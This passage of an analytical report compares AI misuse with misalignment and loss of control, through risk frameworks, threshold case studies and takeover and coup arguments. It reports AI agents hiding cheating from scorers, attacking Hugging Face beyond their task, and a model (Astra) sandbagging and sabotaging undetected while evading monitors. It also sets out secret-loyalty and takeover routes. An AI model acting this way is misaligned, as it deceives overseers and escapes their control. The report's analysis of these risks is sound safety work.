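The comparison so far assumes that machine failures don't adapt. That is reasonable for mistakes but doubtful for misalignment, which Shah and colleagues treat as adversarial. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) includes both kinds of threat in one model, treating an unintentional physical threat as a chance event and a cyberattack as the attacker's decision. An analyst could treat mistakes as chance events and misuse as decisions, but misalignment could be either.

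When dividing a budget, planners should treat a misaligned system as an adversary only if its behaviour changes when the defences change. A chatbot that flatters every user in the same way, whatever checks the developer adds, is better treated as a fault, even though its sycophancy counts as misalignment. The OpenAI agents that tried to hide their cheating from the scorer were more like adversaries. But no agent in METR's catalogue of incidents effectively disabled monitoring, so these systems have adapted less skilfully than a professional criminal might.

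Training can also produce adaptation without any system planning it. If a developer penalises only the cheating that a monitor detects, training may favour versions of the model that cheat in ways the monitor misses. The problem would then shrink in one place and grow in another, as fraud does at a bank.

In the budget example, suppose that adaptive systems recover three quarters of the losses a safeguard blocks, as the fraudsters do. The saving from the first sum spent on machine failure is then:

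$12 million × (1 − 75% × share of prevented losses that came from adaptive systems)

If no failures come from adaptive systems, the saving is $12 million, twice the $6 million from misuse. If a quarter do, the saving is $9.75 million, and if two thirds do, the two savings are equal. If all of them do, the saving is only $3 million, half that from misuse. Modeling misaligned systems as adversaries rather than as faults can therefore reverse the order of priorities, even when the size of each risk stays the same.

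An analyst who can't decide between the two models can use both. This is a case of concept uncertainty, because the analyst doesn't know whether or how the system makes decisions. If every failure came from misalignment and the analyst thought the fault model and the adversary model equally likely, the expected saving would be the average of $12 million and $3 million, or $7.5 million. That is still more than the $6 million from misuse.

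The choice of model also affects the value of a second safeguard. A second monitor helps against faults if it catches what the first one misses. But a system that has learned what both monitors miss can use that gap every time, so the second may add almost nothing. Planning for such a system also has a drawback, much like the worst-case planning that DHS criticised. A developer might spend heavily to stop an AI system from evading its monitors when the system is only making careless errors that ordinary testing would catch.

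Developers can measure adaptation in AI systems more easily than the police can measure it in criminals. Developers can run the same system thousands of times with and without a safeguard, and count the harmful actions that the safeguard doesn't cover. If the safeguard blocks 100 harmful actions and those by other routes rise by 30, the displacement rate is 30%. If those by other routes don't change, the fault model fits. But a system that recognises the test might behave differently outside it, and a rate measured on one model may be too low for a more capable successor.

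## How do today's AI risk frameworks weigh misuse?

The leading AI companies have written down how they decide which harms are serious enough to delay a release, and governments have begun to require such documents. Most of these frameworks list dangerous capabilities or kinds of harm, set a level for each, and attach duties to that level. Usually only a harm on the list can delay a release. None of the frameworks gives misuse a share of the total risk.

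### What each framework covers

NIST's SP 800-30, a guide to assessing risks to information systems, is the oldest framework considered here. Its current version dates from 2012, before modern AI, and divides threats into four groups. Adversarial threats come from hostile people, groups or states, accidental threats from users' mistakes, structural threats from equipment or software failures, and environmental threats from events such as floods. Assessors rate capability, intent and choice of target only for adversarial threats, but they rate the likelihood and impact of every threat on the same scales. An agency can therefore rank espionage against flooding, which the newer AI frameworks don't allow. But an AI agent that goes beyond its task doesn't fit well into any of the four groups, because it isn't a hostile person and its software may be running as built.

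NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance on misuse alone. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1, covers general-purpose models that people could misuse to do serious harm. NIST took comments on this second draft until 15 March 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. No final version is known.

Signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the duties it explains are binding under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess their most powerful models for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also look for other large-scale risks, and the Code's examples include sexual images of children and of adults who haven't consented.

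California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "catastrophic" risks, in which a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A risk counts only if it involves a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to largely follow California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days.

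OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been at version 2 since April 2025, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting it in August 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic use separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both California's law and the European Code.

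| Framework and status in December 2026 | Misuse | Machine failure | Main requirement | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-30 (2012 guidance) | Any hostile person, group or state | Human error, failing equipment or software | Rate likelihood and impact on common scales | AI systems that adapt; misuse by the organisation doing the assessment |
| AI 800-1 (second draft, voluntary) | Deliberate harm, with detail on cyber, chemical and biological risks | None | Estimate and manage misuse risk | Accidents and misalignment |
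| EU Code (voluntary, linked to binding law) | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Loss of control | Release a model only if its risks are acceptable | Harm that isn't large-scale |
| SB 53 (in force) | Expert help with weapons; autonomous attacks and crimes that someone ordered | Autonomous attacks and crimes that nobody ordered; evasion of control | Publish a framework, follow it, report incidents | Smaller incidents; lawful federal activity |
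| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California, with faster reports | Much as in California |
| OpenAI (version 2, being rewritten) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | AI self-improvement; misaligned use of dangerous abilities | Safeguards before release at the High level, and during development at Critical | Fraud, sexual images, surveillance |
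| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Chemical and biological weapons; misuse of automated research | Sabotage by misaligned systems; automated research | Safeguards, and a risk report every three to six months | A cyber threshold; fraud, sexual images, surveillance |
| Google (version 3.1) | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Misalignment, combined with AI research | Plans to reduce the risk at critical levels | Most fraud, sexual images, surveillance |

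The company frameworks differ considerably on cyberattacks. OpenAI and Google both have thresholds for hacking ability, while Anthropic's table of thresholds has none. Anthropic still tests its models for this ability and restricts their use, but its main policy doesn't specify what level would call for a delay.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers both misuse and misalignment, so counting the rows for each wouldn't show how Anthropic weighs the two. Anthropic recommends that any developer that reaches this threshold show that hostile states, its own staff and its AI models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The controls on staff should apply "up to and including the company's CEO". This is one of the few places where a framework treats the developer itself as a possible threat actor.

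### How a threshold works as a weight

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would add $200 million a year to fraud losses and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that costs $500 billion. The expected annual loss from the attack is $50 million, so a company that ranked the two by expected loss would work on fraud first. But if its framework sets a threshold only for the attack, only the risk of an attack can delay the release, however large the fraud losses grow.

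There are good reasons to accept this. The 1 in 10,000 is a guess, and if the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from the attack is $500 million, more than the loss from fraud. A society can also recover from many small frauds and improve its defences as it goes, which may be impossible after an attack of that size. Delaying one model does little to reduce fraud if criminals can use older ones. A company that gives fraud no weight in the release decision still has to deal with it by other means.

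A company can change how much weight it gives a misuse risk without changing its list of risks, by moving the threshold. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which had covered models that significantly help threat actors. It now covers models that can replace the scarce specialists a weapons project would otherwise have to recruit. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and assumes that a lack of experts is the only obstacle that counts. The first part of the objection is right, because a model that doubled a capable team's chance of success without replacing its best scientist could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

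Anthropic doesn't promise to pause whenever a model crosses a threshold. It commits to delaying a model that reaches the automated research threshold, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead over competitors. It argues that if one careful company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but under this policy the weight given to a harm depends partly on what competitors do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, considers it better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments a company won't follow. GovAI's staff also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

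Companies can also delay a model's release for reasons other than the thresholds in their frameworks. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public although its policy didn't require it to. A framework therefore sets a minimum weight for the harms it lists, and managers can give those harms more weight.

An AI company usually sets its own risk thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of Google's framework, approves of the stricter security standard for misuse risks but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. SB 53 requires a company to publish its thresholds and follow its framework, but still lets the company set the thresholds.

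### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's framework sets High and Critical levels for each dangerous capability it tracks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

Under the definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

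- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have included some of those flaws, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer and combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

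The threshold is based on what the model can do, regardless of who or what starts an attack. OpenAI therefore had to guard both against criminals who use Astra and against attacks that Astra might start by itself. The decision doesn't indicate which OpenAI thought more likely, and it didn't need to, because the company required safeguards for both.

The main published figure on misuse is that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. The failure rate thus fell from 41% to 8.5%. An adaptive adversary can try again, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

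1 − 0.915^10 = 59%

This calculation shows why a refusal rate above 90% isn't enough protection by itself. It isn't an estimate of how often criminals get through, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also scans conversations and watches for suspicious accounts.

To test for misalignment, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems, as its agents had done in July. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But in the simulated trials described earlier, the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release Astra attacked targets outside its task more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be right, because the tests differed and OpenAI had designed its own around an incident it already understood. Together, they make OpenAI's claim that Astra is its "most aligned model to date"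 less certain.

Monitoring is OpenAI's second layer of defence against misalignment, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra's written reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. However, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

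OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. In between, it paused some training for two weeks and held back a larger training run until 28 August. The threshold was only part of the reason for these delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face as the other reason for tighter safeguards. At first, OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that these limits would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own security weaknesses.

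OpenAI has since put more emphasis on the model's own behaviour. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes stronger requirements for evidence of alignment throughout training, and says OpenAI was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. By 1 December OpenAI had proposed that all companies adopt common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that each company prove its safeguards are adequate before a model passes a limit. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would apply to general ability rather than to a list of harms. The first test would be whether people can still monitor the model, which matters more for loss of control than for fraud. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and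 miss some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures.

### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) describes the tests the company ran before releasing the model. Its findings on weapons, AI research and misalignment are based on different kinds of evidence.

Anthropic treated the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, but did not think it could replace the specialists needed for a new weapon. The model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the higher threshold. Anthropic therefore kept the expanded biological safeguards it already used for similar models.

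The threshold for AI research is more quantitative. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of progress, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. In Anthropic's example, the effective computing power behind a model normally grows ninefold in a year, so at double the pace it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing these staff and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling.

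Misalignment has no comparable score. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm to be low, citing the argument in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The argument links several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The report also lists ways these claims could be wrong, such as the models being more aware of tests than Anthropic believes. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which may catch errors but isn't an independent check on Claude.

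"Low" is therefore a judgement about a whole argument, while the finding on novel weapons comes from a model's performance on tests. Neither is a probability or an expected loss, so readers can't tell from the system card whether Anthropic thinks misuse or misalignment is the larger risk.

The results on more ordinary misuse were mixed. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but it handled requests about tracking people, surveillance and influence operations worse. When tested as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model compared. Anthropic describes the model's overall performance on these policies as broadly comparable to that of Opus 5, so the declines may be small, but it released the model despite them. A similar decline on biological weapons would have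 raised the question of whether Anthropic still met its own standard, but no threshold applied to surveillance.

An AI developer can act against a harm without setting a threshold for it, as Anthropic has done with hacking. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and plans to give verified professionals broader access. The rerouting substantially restricts paying customers, and Anthropic's table of thresholds didn't require it.

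### Fraud, sexual abuse and surveillance

Critics complain that the frameworks cover catastrophic misuse but leave out the kinds that already hurt many people. This is largely true of the three companies' frameworks, and the omission is deliberate. OpenAI, for example, tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

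Fraud passes the first two tests but fails the third, severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. All the losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025, with or without AI, came to $21 billion, about a tenth of the $200 billion that "hundreds of billions" implies at minimum. Fraud also isn't new. AI-generated sexual images may be impossible to withdraw once they spread, but they cause little financial loss and don't kill thousands of people. Surveillance has no agreed unit of harm, so it could fail the measurability test before anyone assessed its severity.

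The $1 billion threshold in SB 53 applies to a single incident, which excludes almost all fraud even if total losses are enormous. Complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI involved losses of about $40,000 each, so it would take 25,000 of them to reach the threshold. The law could cover a single fraud that an AI system ran by itself and that stole more than $1 billion, but nothing like that has happened. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it does not cover legal federal surveillance programmes.

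The criticism applies less to other frameworks. The European Code's examples include sexual images, privacy and democratic processes, although a company still has to decide that the risk is large enough to count as systemic. When NIST announced the first draft of AI 800-1 in 2024, it named sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. That makes the draft the broadest of the AI documents on misuse, but it is not binding.

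Google's framework is an intermediate case. Since version 3.0, it has had a threshold for models that people could use to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes settings, as quoted in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. An election campaign of false messages might qualify. A romance scam substantially changes one victim's beliefs and behaviour, but probably wouldn't qualify unless it ran on a huge scale. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 and now relies on its usage rules and investigations for that risk.

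### How well usage policies work

The developers reply that other rules cover everyday misuse. Anthropic wants its scaling policy to stay focused on catastrophes, and leaves other concerns to its research on social effects and its Usage Policy, which customers accept. A company can enforce usage rules every day without delaying a release, by training a model to refuse, scanning conversations and closing accounts.

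*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, takes this reasoning further. It rates even biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes when a company keeps the model on its own servers, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument applies better to fraud than to weapons, since fraud consists of many small losses and a developer can respond after the first few. But it depends on somebody noticing the misuse, and victims of AI-assisted fraud and surveillance often can't. A developer also can't withdraw a model that offenders have downloaded to their own computers.

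Some evidence favours the developers. Hughes and colleagues studied criminal forums and found signs that restrictions on mainstream chatbots were limiting new kinds of harm. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users by October 2025. It also reports that Astra responds more safely than Sol when asked to help commit fraud as an agent, though its overview gives no figure.

Other cases show that enforcement depends on whether a company is willing and able to look for misuse. Grok's makers had promoted its lack of restrictions, Microsoft cut off its Israeli military customer only after journalists' reports, and the US defence department excluded Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its ban on mass surveillance. Usage policies are easiest to enforce against small fraudsters and hardest to enforce against governments, which can do much more harm.

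None of this shows what share of everyday misuse the developers stop. The number of closed accounts can rise because enforcement has improved or because more criminals have arrived. A company could estimate the share by having testers open accounts and behave like scammers. If it caught 80 of 100 test accounts, and caught real networks at the same rate, then closing 40 networks would imply about 50 in total, with ten undetected. If it caught only 10 of the 100, closing 40 would imply about 400. The company would underestimate the total if real criminals hide better than testers do, but it would still learn more than it would from counting closures.

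Developers could also give everyday misuse some weight in the release decision without treating it as a catastrophe. For example, a company could promise that if a new model helps with surveillance or fraud noticeably more often than the last one, it will fix the model before releasing it. The main objection is that a model can pass such a test by refusing too much. A woman who thinks her former partner has put a tracker in her car needs to ask many of the same questions as a stalker, so the company would have to measure wrongful refusals as well.

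## Should misuse count for more or less than loss of control?

The AI companies' frameworks require safeguards against both misuse and loss of control but don't rank the two. Researchers disagree about which should come first. Some choose misuse because people are the proven source of harm, and others choose loss of control because nobody could undo the worst case. Two further arguments concern misuse on a larger scale than any past computer crime. In one, a small group uses AI to seize power, and in the other, cheap weapons let almost anyone cause a catastrophe.

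### People as the proven danger

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for the first view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society and stayed under human control. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

A speculative risk, in their sense, is one whose true probability may be zero, and research could show that it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade is different, because whether war happens depends on choices nobody has made yet.

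"AI as Normal Technology" doubts that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no access to the evidence that would distinguish a fraudster from a marketer, because that evidence is in the attacker's other software. The paper recommends putting the main defences where attacks arrive, using email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials. Many of these defences would also hinder a misaligned system, so some of the spending would address both risks.

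Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than any catastrophe, including catastrophic misuse. Surveillance is often misuse in the broad sense, while inequality is mostly a structural harm.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anybody had decided to trust them with anything. This exposed a weakness in Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, which assumed that organisations would not trust a system with anything important until it had behaved well in less important work. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how fast AI could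 improve in a single field such as hacking.

They reply that the bad behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, which gave people time to respond. They add that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. This is a fair account of what happened at Hugging Face. But early warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had let the tests go on despite earlier signs of trouble.

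### Loss of control as the worst case

Paul Christiano helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT, led safety at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three lectures in November 2026, he said that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He would put the chance at about 50% if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He hopes for better, but considers the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies.

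His argument starts from training, where developers reward models for high scores and some models learn to cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. AI is also beginning to automate AI research, so within a year or two companies could be running huge numbers of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything, without a reliable way to check what those agents are trying to do.

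Others who worry about misalignment disagree about how bad it already is. In *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers use anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every field. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but worries about future ones.

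Some analysts give loss of control priority because it may be irreversible. A bank can learn from each fraud and improve its checks, but nobody could use the lessons of a successful AI takeover. An analyst who waits for a historical rate of takeovers before taking the risk seriously will therefore wait too long.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of this risk have no foundation and often differ by orders of magnitude between forecasters. They think governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Christiano agrees that he has no quantitative model or comparable past events, and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion. But an unfounded estimate can be too low as well as too high, and he points to cheating and deception that investigators have already observed. Those observations show that the risk deserves study and precautions,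 though they can't show whether it is nearer 5% or 50%.

### A small group that seizes power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes a danger that combines human intent with an outcome that could be as hard to reverse as an AI takeover. People who want to seize a country normally need soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and enough refusals will stop them. If AI could do this work, they would no longer need that cooperation. The paper's summary names the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and says they could succeed even in established democracies.

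The report identifies three routes:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a system that many institutions later use.
- A few people could get exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

Refusing requests and closing accounts offer little protection against a misuser who controls the model or writes its rules. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several outside bodies. They also propose that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

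However, coup plotters need AI that obeys them. A commenter on the version of *AI-enabled coups* posted on the forum LessWrong joked that alignment would seem to be working if AI systems took over a country and handed it to the person who had asked for it. Anyone who expects alignment to fail therefore has less reason to worry about coups and more reason to worry about the AI itself. The commenter also argued that a plotter would make a takeover by misaligned AI much easier, since he would have to trust the AI with power and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check.

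Invented numbers show how the ranking depends on alignment. Suppose there is an 80% chance that developers keep AI obedient. If they do, a small group has a 5% chance of seizing power with it, and if they don't, the AI has a 30% chance of taking over:

coup: 80% × 5% = 4%

AI takeover: 20% × 30% = 6%

If better research raises the 80% to 95%, the chance of a coup rises to 4.75% and the chance of a takeover falls to 1.5%. Progress on alignment therefore makes coups relatively more important, which is the reply to the commenter. If the second half of the comment is right, preventing coups also prevents some takeovers.

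### Cheap means of destruction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One of his examples is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. In any large population, a few people would use such a weapon whatever the consequences for themselves, so their rarity matters less than the number of people who have the means.

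If N people could cause a catastrophe and each independently has a probability p of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p, the chance that any one person with the means for misuse will act on them in a given year, is one in a million. If 1,000 specialists have the means, the chance that at least one will do so is 0.1% a year. If a million people have them, the chance is 63%, even though people's motives are the same.

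Bostrom's remedy could itself be misused. He argued that the world could protect itself only with far stronger global governance and far more preventive policing, which might include constant surveillance of everyone. The Dutch population register shows how much harm an occupier can do with far less information. Such powers would also help the coup plotters whom Davidson and colleagues fear. Bostrom recognised the danger of tyranny. He didn't claim that the world is certainly vulnerable, and he thought the hypothesis supported these measures only in proportion to its probability.

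It is also unclear whether AI will make mass killing easy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, points out that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make each of these harder to get. They call this resilience and prefer it to limiting who may have powerful AI, partly because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. Resilience is a good defence against a grey ball but not against Bostrom's black ball, which is by definition a weapon that ordinary defences can't stop. Nobody knows whether such a weapon exists.

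### Is past computing a fair guide?

Much of this disagreement is about the reference class, the set of past cases that an analyst uses to judge a new one. If AI agents belong with earlier software, the history of computing suggests that accidents and crime will be common and that no machine will resist being switched off. Otherwise, that history may be of little use for judging the worst case.

Kapoor and Narayanan have useful precedents. For years, freely downloadable programs have been better than unaided experts at finding software flaws, yet they became mainly tools for defenders. When worms began to spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay credits the recovery to better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who report flaws. Nobody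 had to restrict access to computers. The essay also acknowledges that attackers had the advantage for a while and that this harmed people.

Software has also escaped its maker's control before. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, compares the recent incidents with the Morris worm, which infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet, within a day. Experts set up a dedicated emergency team in response. Azhar thinks today's models can do much the same and more, because they can search what people know about networks and act on it with something like discretion.

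The journalist Derek Thompson sees a sharper break from earlier technology. He writes that if the argument for superintelligence is right, AI could improve itself in a way that has no precedent, whereas cars never turned themselves into fighter jets. That condition matters because people still play a large part in improving AI.

Both sides agree that history can't be used to estimate a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI risk has no useful reference class, which is close to what Christiano says. Narayanan and Kapoor use history to judge how fast people adopt a technology and which defences work. This is consistent, but it means they can't show from history that the chance of a takeover is low.

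A simple calculation shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a disaster has the same independent chance of happening every year. A record of n years without one rules out, with 95% confidence, any annual chance above

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Seventy years of computing without a machine takeover put an upper limit of about 4% on the yearly chance of one. But AI agents became common only in 2025, and two years without a takeover put the upper limit at 78%. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk, and even a 4% yearly chance wouldn't be reassuring.

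The history of computing helps predict misuse, because criminals still want money and still need a way to collect it. Ordinary software errors are also a reasonable guide to AI mistakes. History is a poor guide to systems that change their behaviour in response to a defence. The Morris worm copied itself by a fixed rule and didn't look for a new method when administrators blocked the old one. OpenAI's agents did look for new methods, although ordinary security could still have stopped them. History will become a worse guide if later systems' ability to evade security improves faster than security does.

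### When a tiny probability dominates

Some people argue that loss of control should come first even if it is very unlikely, because the loss would be so large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse of AI kills 100,000 people every year, and that each year brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of control that kills all 8 billion people. The expected deaths are:

misuse: 100,000 a year

loss of control: 8 billion ÷ 1,000 = 8 million a year

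On these figures, loss of control causes 80 times as many expected deaths as misuse. But if its chance is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, its expected deaths fall to 8,000, less than a tenth of those from misuse. The two are equal at 1 in 80,000. Loss of control has never happened, and no record or test can distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, so the ranking depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

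The values are just as hard to settle. For someone who also counts a trillion future people who would never be born, loss of control outweighs misuse even if its probability is only about 1 in 10 million. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people give extinction almost unlimited weight for this reason, and that calculations with infinite losses tend to produce absurd results.

Misuse has extreme cases too. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance that somebody releases an engineered disease that kills a billion people adds a million expected deaths a year, ten times the number from everyday misuse in the example. A very large worst case is therefore not a reason to give loss of control more weight than misuse.

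The calculation also doesn't show which policy would help. Suppose that allowing only a few companies to have powerful AI lowers the annual chance of losing control from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000, which prevents 800,000 expected deaths. If the policy also adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dictatorship that kills a billion people, it adds a million expected deaths and does more harm than good.

Christiano and MIRI don't need the argument from tiny probabilities, because they think the chance of losing control is large. In the example, a 10% chance means 800 million expected deaths, and no reasonable change to the misuse figure would reverse the ranking. It would be useful to know whether the chance is anywhere near 10%, but we can't learn that from the calculation.

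### What experts say when asked

Surveys show what specialists believe, but they can't supply the missing evidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those invited took part.

One question gave 11 scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The five that most respondents thought deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern were:

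| Scenario | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Spread of false information, for example through deepfakes | 86% |
| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI making economic inequality worse | 71% |

The first four are mostly misuse. The list also included a scenario in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, but it didn't reach the top five.

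Respondents to the same survey also estimated the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. One group gave a median of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause it. A separate group gave a median of 10% for the chance that it would result from people's inability to control advanced AI. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. The discrepancy is a reason not to rely on either figure, and it probably reflects the wording, since a question that describes a route to disaster makes the disaster easier to imagine.

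In June 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a smaller survey that compared the routes directly. They approached 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 answered. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely various causes were. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control or gradually steers the future, which left the other half for war, deliberate misuse and everything else. The respondents had chosen careers in reducing such risks, so their answers are better evidence of how one community divided its worries than of how large the danger is.

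Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026, and the respondents to either might answer differently now. Together, the surveys suggest that researchers put misuse first when they think about harm in general, but give loss of control at least as much weight as misuse when they think about extinction.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Critics often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. They then said how worried they were about different risks.

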